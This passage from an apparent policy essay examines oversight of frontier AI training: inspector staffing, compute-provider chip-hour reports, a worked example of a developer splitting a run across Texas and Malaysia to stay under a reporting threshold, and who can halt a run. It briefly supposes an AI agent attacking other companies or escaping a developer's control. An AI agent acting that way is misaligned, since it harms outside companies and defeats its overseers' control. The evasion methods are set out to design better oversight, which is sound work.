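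These numbers hold only if a developer needs as much attention as a very large bank and every data center needs two people, whatever its size and whether or not it does frontier work. They exclude managers, night shifts, cover for leave and sites that Epoch AI does not track. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. If the rest is in sites of similar size, two residents at every site would come to about 417 people, or from 243 to 640 across that range.

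The number of sites also changes quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI tracked just over 60 in July. Some of the increase since then comes from wider coverage, because those sites accounted for only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing. Still, every new campus would need two more residents, while a developer that rented five new campuses could keep the same team. Data centers and developers would need about the same number of residents at 45 to 60 sites, and Epoch AI's count is already higher.

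A regulator could cut its staff from 192 people to 64 by having each pair of inspectors divide their week among three nearby sites. Each site would then have no inspector on most days.

If each person costs $300,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the largest team, with 312 people, would cost about $94 million a year. Finding people who can read training code and would work for a government salary would probably be harder than raising that money. Data center inspectors mostly need other skills, such as electrical engineering and network maintenance, so hiring them would not take many people away from the teams at developers.

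Relatively few companies would need to take part in automatic reporting. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But SpaceX is not among them, so a reporting duty limited to those five would have missed both Colossus sites.

### A training run on two campuses

Suppose an American developer trains a model for 60 days on two campuses at once, one in Texas owned by an American compute provider and one in Malaysia owned by a Malaysian provider. The machines in Texas perform 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and those in Malaysia perform 0.6 × 10²⁶. The law requires developers to declare any run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

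The whole run takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each provider sees a customer below the threshold, so neither would have to report the customer as large or have any reason to report it as suspicious. Heim and colleagues expected splitting to be difficult if governments set the threshold slightly above existing models. Since a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. This reasoning holds for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a developer needs only two providers to hide this smaller one.

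Automatic reports would solve the problem if both providers had to send their chip-hours even for customers far below the threshold. If all the chips are H100s with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the regulator can add up the reports like this:

| | Texas | Malaysia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 62.5 million | 41.7 million | 104.2 million |
| FLOP at 30 percent utilization | 0.68 × 10²⁶ | 0.45 × 10²⁶ | 1.13 × 10²⁶ |
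| FLOP at 40 percent utilization | 0.90 × 10²⁶ | 0.60 × 10²⁶ | 1.50 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP at 50 percent utilization | 1.13 × 10²⁶ | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | 1.88 × 10²⁶ |

The regulator does not know that the true utilization was 40 percent, but any utilization above 27 percent puts the total over the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The two campuses together perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the run crosses the threshold on day 40. If the providers reported monthly, the regulator would find out only after the run had finished. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total, which would let the regulator predict the crossing within the first week if reports came daily.

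The regulator then compares the total with what the developer declared. If the developer declared a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figures agree. If it declared only the Texas part, 41.7 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. Provided the Malaysian company's records are correct, this gap proves that the declaration doesn't cover all the computing the developer rented, but not that the developer hid any training. The developer may have used the Malaysian chips to answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments, or it may have left them idle. It may also have counted differently, for example by leaving out the inference that produces rollouts.

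Adding up the chip-hours does not help if the developer falsely declares two separate runs, one of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one of 0.6 × 10²⁶, because the chip-hours match the declaration. To detect the lie, the regulator needs to know how much data the campuses exchanged. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, each campus sends about two terabytes whenever the copies of the model combine their adjustments. 100,000 such exchanges would send 200,000 terabytes in each direction, while two unrelated runs would exchange almost nothing. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

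The developer could avoid most of this traffic by training in Texas first, then sending a checkpoint to Malaysia and continuing there. The regulator could easily mistake a single transfer of a few terabytes for a backup. A resident at the developer would be more likely to find out, because they should be able to tell from the Malaysian job's log whether it started from scratch or from the Texas model.

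Even correct reports from both providers would miss a third campus whose owner did not report. To address this, the law could forbid developers to train on machines whose operators don't report to the regulator. American officials could enforce that rule at the developer's headquarters, and the Malaysian company would have to report if it wanted the contract. Heim and colleagues suggest another approach for allied countries, in which providers would report to the government of the country where the customer is based. The Malaysian provider would then report to Washington.

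### Who can stop a run?

The developer can stop a run most precisely, because its engineers can end one job and leave everything else running. They would lose only the work since the last checkpoint.

Saved progress also makes a stop easy to undo, because the developer could send the latest checkpoint to another campus over a fast link within minutes and continue the job there. A stop order would have to cover the checkpoints as well as the job, and the regulator would have to send it to every provider the developer uses. Deleting the checkpoints would destroy evidence, so the order should instead bar anyone from using them until investigators have examined them.

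As an enforcer, the compute provider can close the customer's account, take back the machines, disconnect the network or cut the power. Heim and colleagues write that a provider can easily cut off an account but cannot single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. A managed service whose software starts each job may be able to. To stop one training run, Oracle might have to stop all of OpenAI's work in a hall, including a model that a hospital was using. It could first reduce the number of machines available to OpenAI while the regulator investigates.

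The best way to stop an AI agent depends on the danger. If the agent is attacking other companies, disconnecting the outside network isolates it and preserves what is in the machines' memory for investigators. Cutting the power is more certain to stop the agent at that site, but it erases the memory and could affect other customers. AIAIAI.FYI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor as users of Colossus 2. If they share a power line, cutting power to one would cut it to all three. A resident at the site could find out in advance which breakers supply which customers.

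Stopping one campus may only delay a run that uses two. In the example, the run is half finished after 30 days. If the Texas provider then cut off the developer but the Malaysian provider did not, the machines in Malaysia could finish the remaining 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP alone in 75 days, instead of the 30 that both campuses would need together. An American order to the developer should stop the run at both campuses, but if the developer refused or had lost control of the job, the US would need Malaysia's help.

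American officials appear to have no clear federal power to order such a stop. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that Biden's executive order and the proposed cloud rules would have let the government restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. But neither explicitly authorized it to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and the restrictions did not cover American developers. S.5061 would not grant this power. California's ASSURE Act would, but only to state officials and only in an emergency.

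In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to decide which companies could get a new AI model. Trahan complained that it did so with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press. Such controls restrict who can use a finished model, but they do not stop the machines training the next one.

A law on stopping runs would have to settle who gives the order and who carries it out. The regulator could sensibly contact the developer first, since the developer can stop a run with the least damage to other work, and turn to the provider if the developer refuses, does not respond within minutes or cannot control its own systems. Heim and colleagues add that providers and regulators need a formal communication channel. Without one, an Oracle engineer who received a shutdown order overnight might spend the first hour checking whether it was real.

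### Shared ownership and shared blame

Automatic reports are most useful when the provider has no stake in the developer's success, but several of the largest providers have one. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic. If Amazon reported a discrepancy and the regulator stopped Anthropic's next model, Amazon could lose rent and its shares in Anthropic could fall in value. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

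When the provider and the developer are the same company, the comparison is much less useful. Meta's data center staff and its AI researchers could send the regulator matching figures because both took them from the same database. Heim and colleagues suggest that overseeing such companies may require direct inspections and a scheme to protect whistleblowers. The regulator could also check the company's figures against outside records, such as chip makers' sales and the utility's electricity data.

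At Colossus 2, SpaceX uses some of the machines and rents others to Anthropic, a competitor. SpaceX might report every small irregularity in Anthropic's use and overlook larger ones in its own, but an inspector at the site could apply the same checks to the machines each company uses.

Even honest companies may blame each other when something goes wrong. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights because a guard failed to search a technician who had used a password that the developer should have canceled. Each company could blame the other for the theft. Financial regulators avoid part of this problem by keeping the bank responsible even when they also oversee its cloud provider. An AI law could likewise hold the developer responsible for the model, the total computing and the choice of provider. The provider would be responsible for its chip records, the physical security of the site and the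 shutdown procedure.

When chip-hours are missing, the developer may say the machines were broken while the provider says they worked. The regulator should collect each company's figures before the two can compare them, because otherwise the companies may agree privately on what to report. The regulator could then check the provider's repair records or ask an inspector to look at the machines.

Overseers can also miss something because each group assumes the other has checked it. The inspector at Abilene may assume that the team at OpenAI has asked about the new cable, when the team doesn't know about it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can reach the wrong conclusion when they examine one component as if it represented the whole company. A single regulator could assign each developer to one official, who would receive every report about it from both its offices and the data centers.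 Warner's bills would instead send models to the NSA and electricity figures to the Energy Department, the Environmental Protection Agency or a state government, without giving any of them the task of comparing the two.

Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding. If Google and Microsoft joined, its members would include both AI developers and the data center owners that rent to them, and the regulator would share their conflicts of interest. A government agency would be more independent of the companies. But if the industry captured a single agency, or the White House pressured it, oversight could fail at developers and data centers at the same time. With two agencies, one might still publicly contradict the other.
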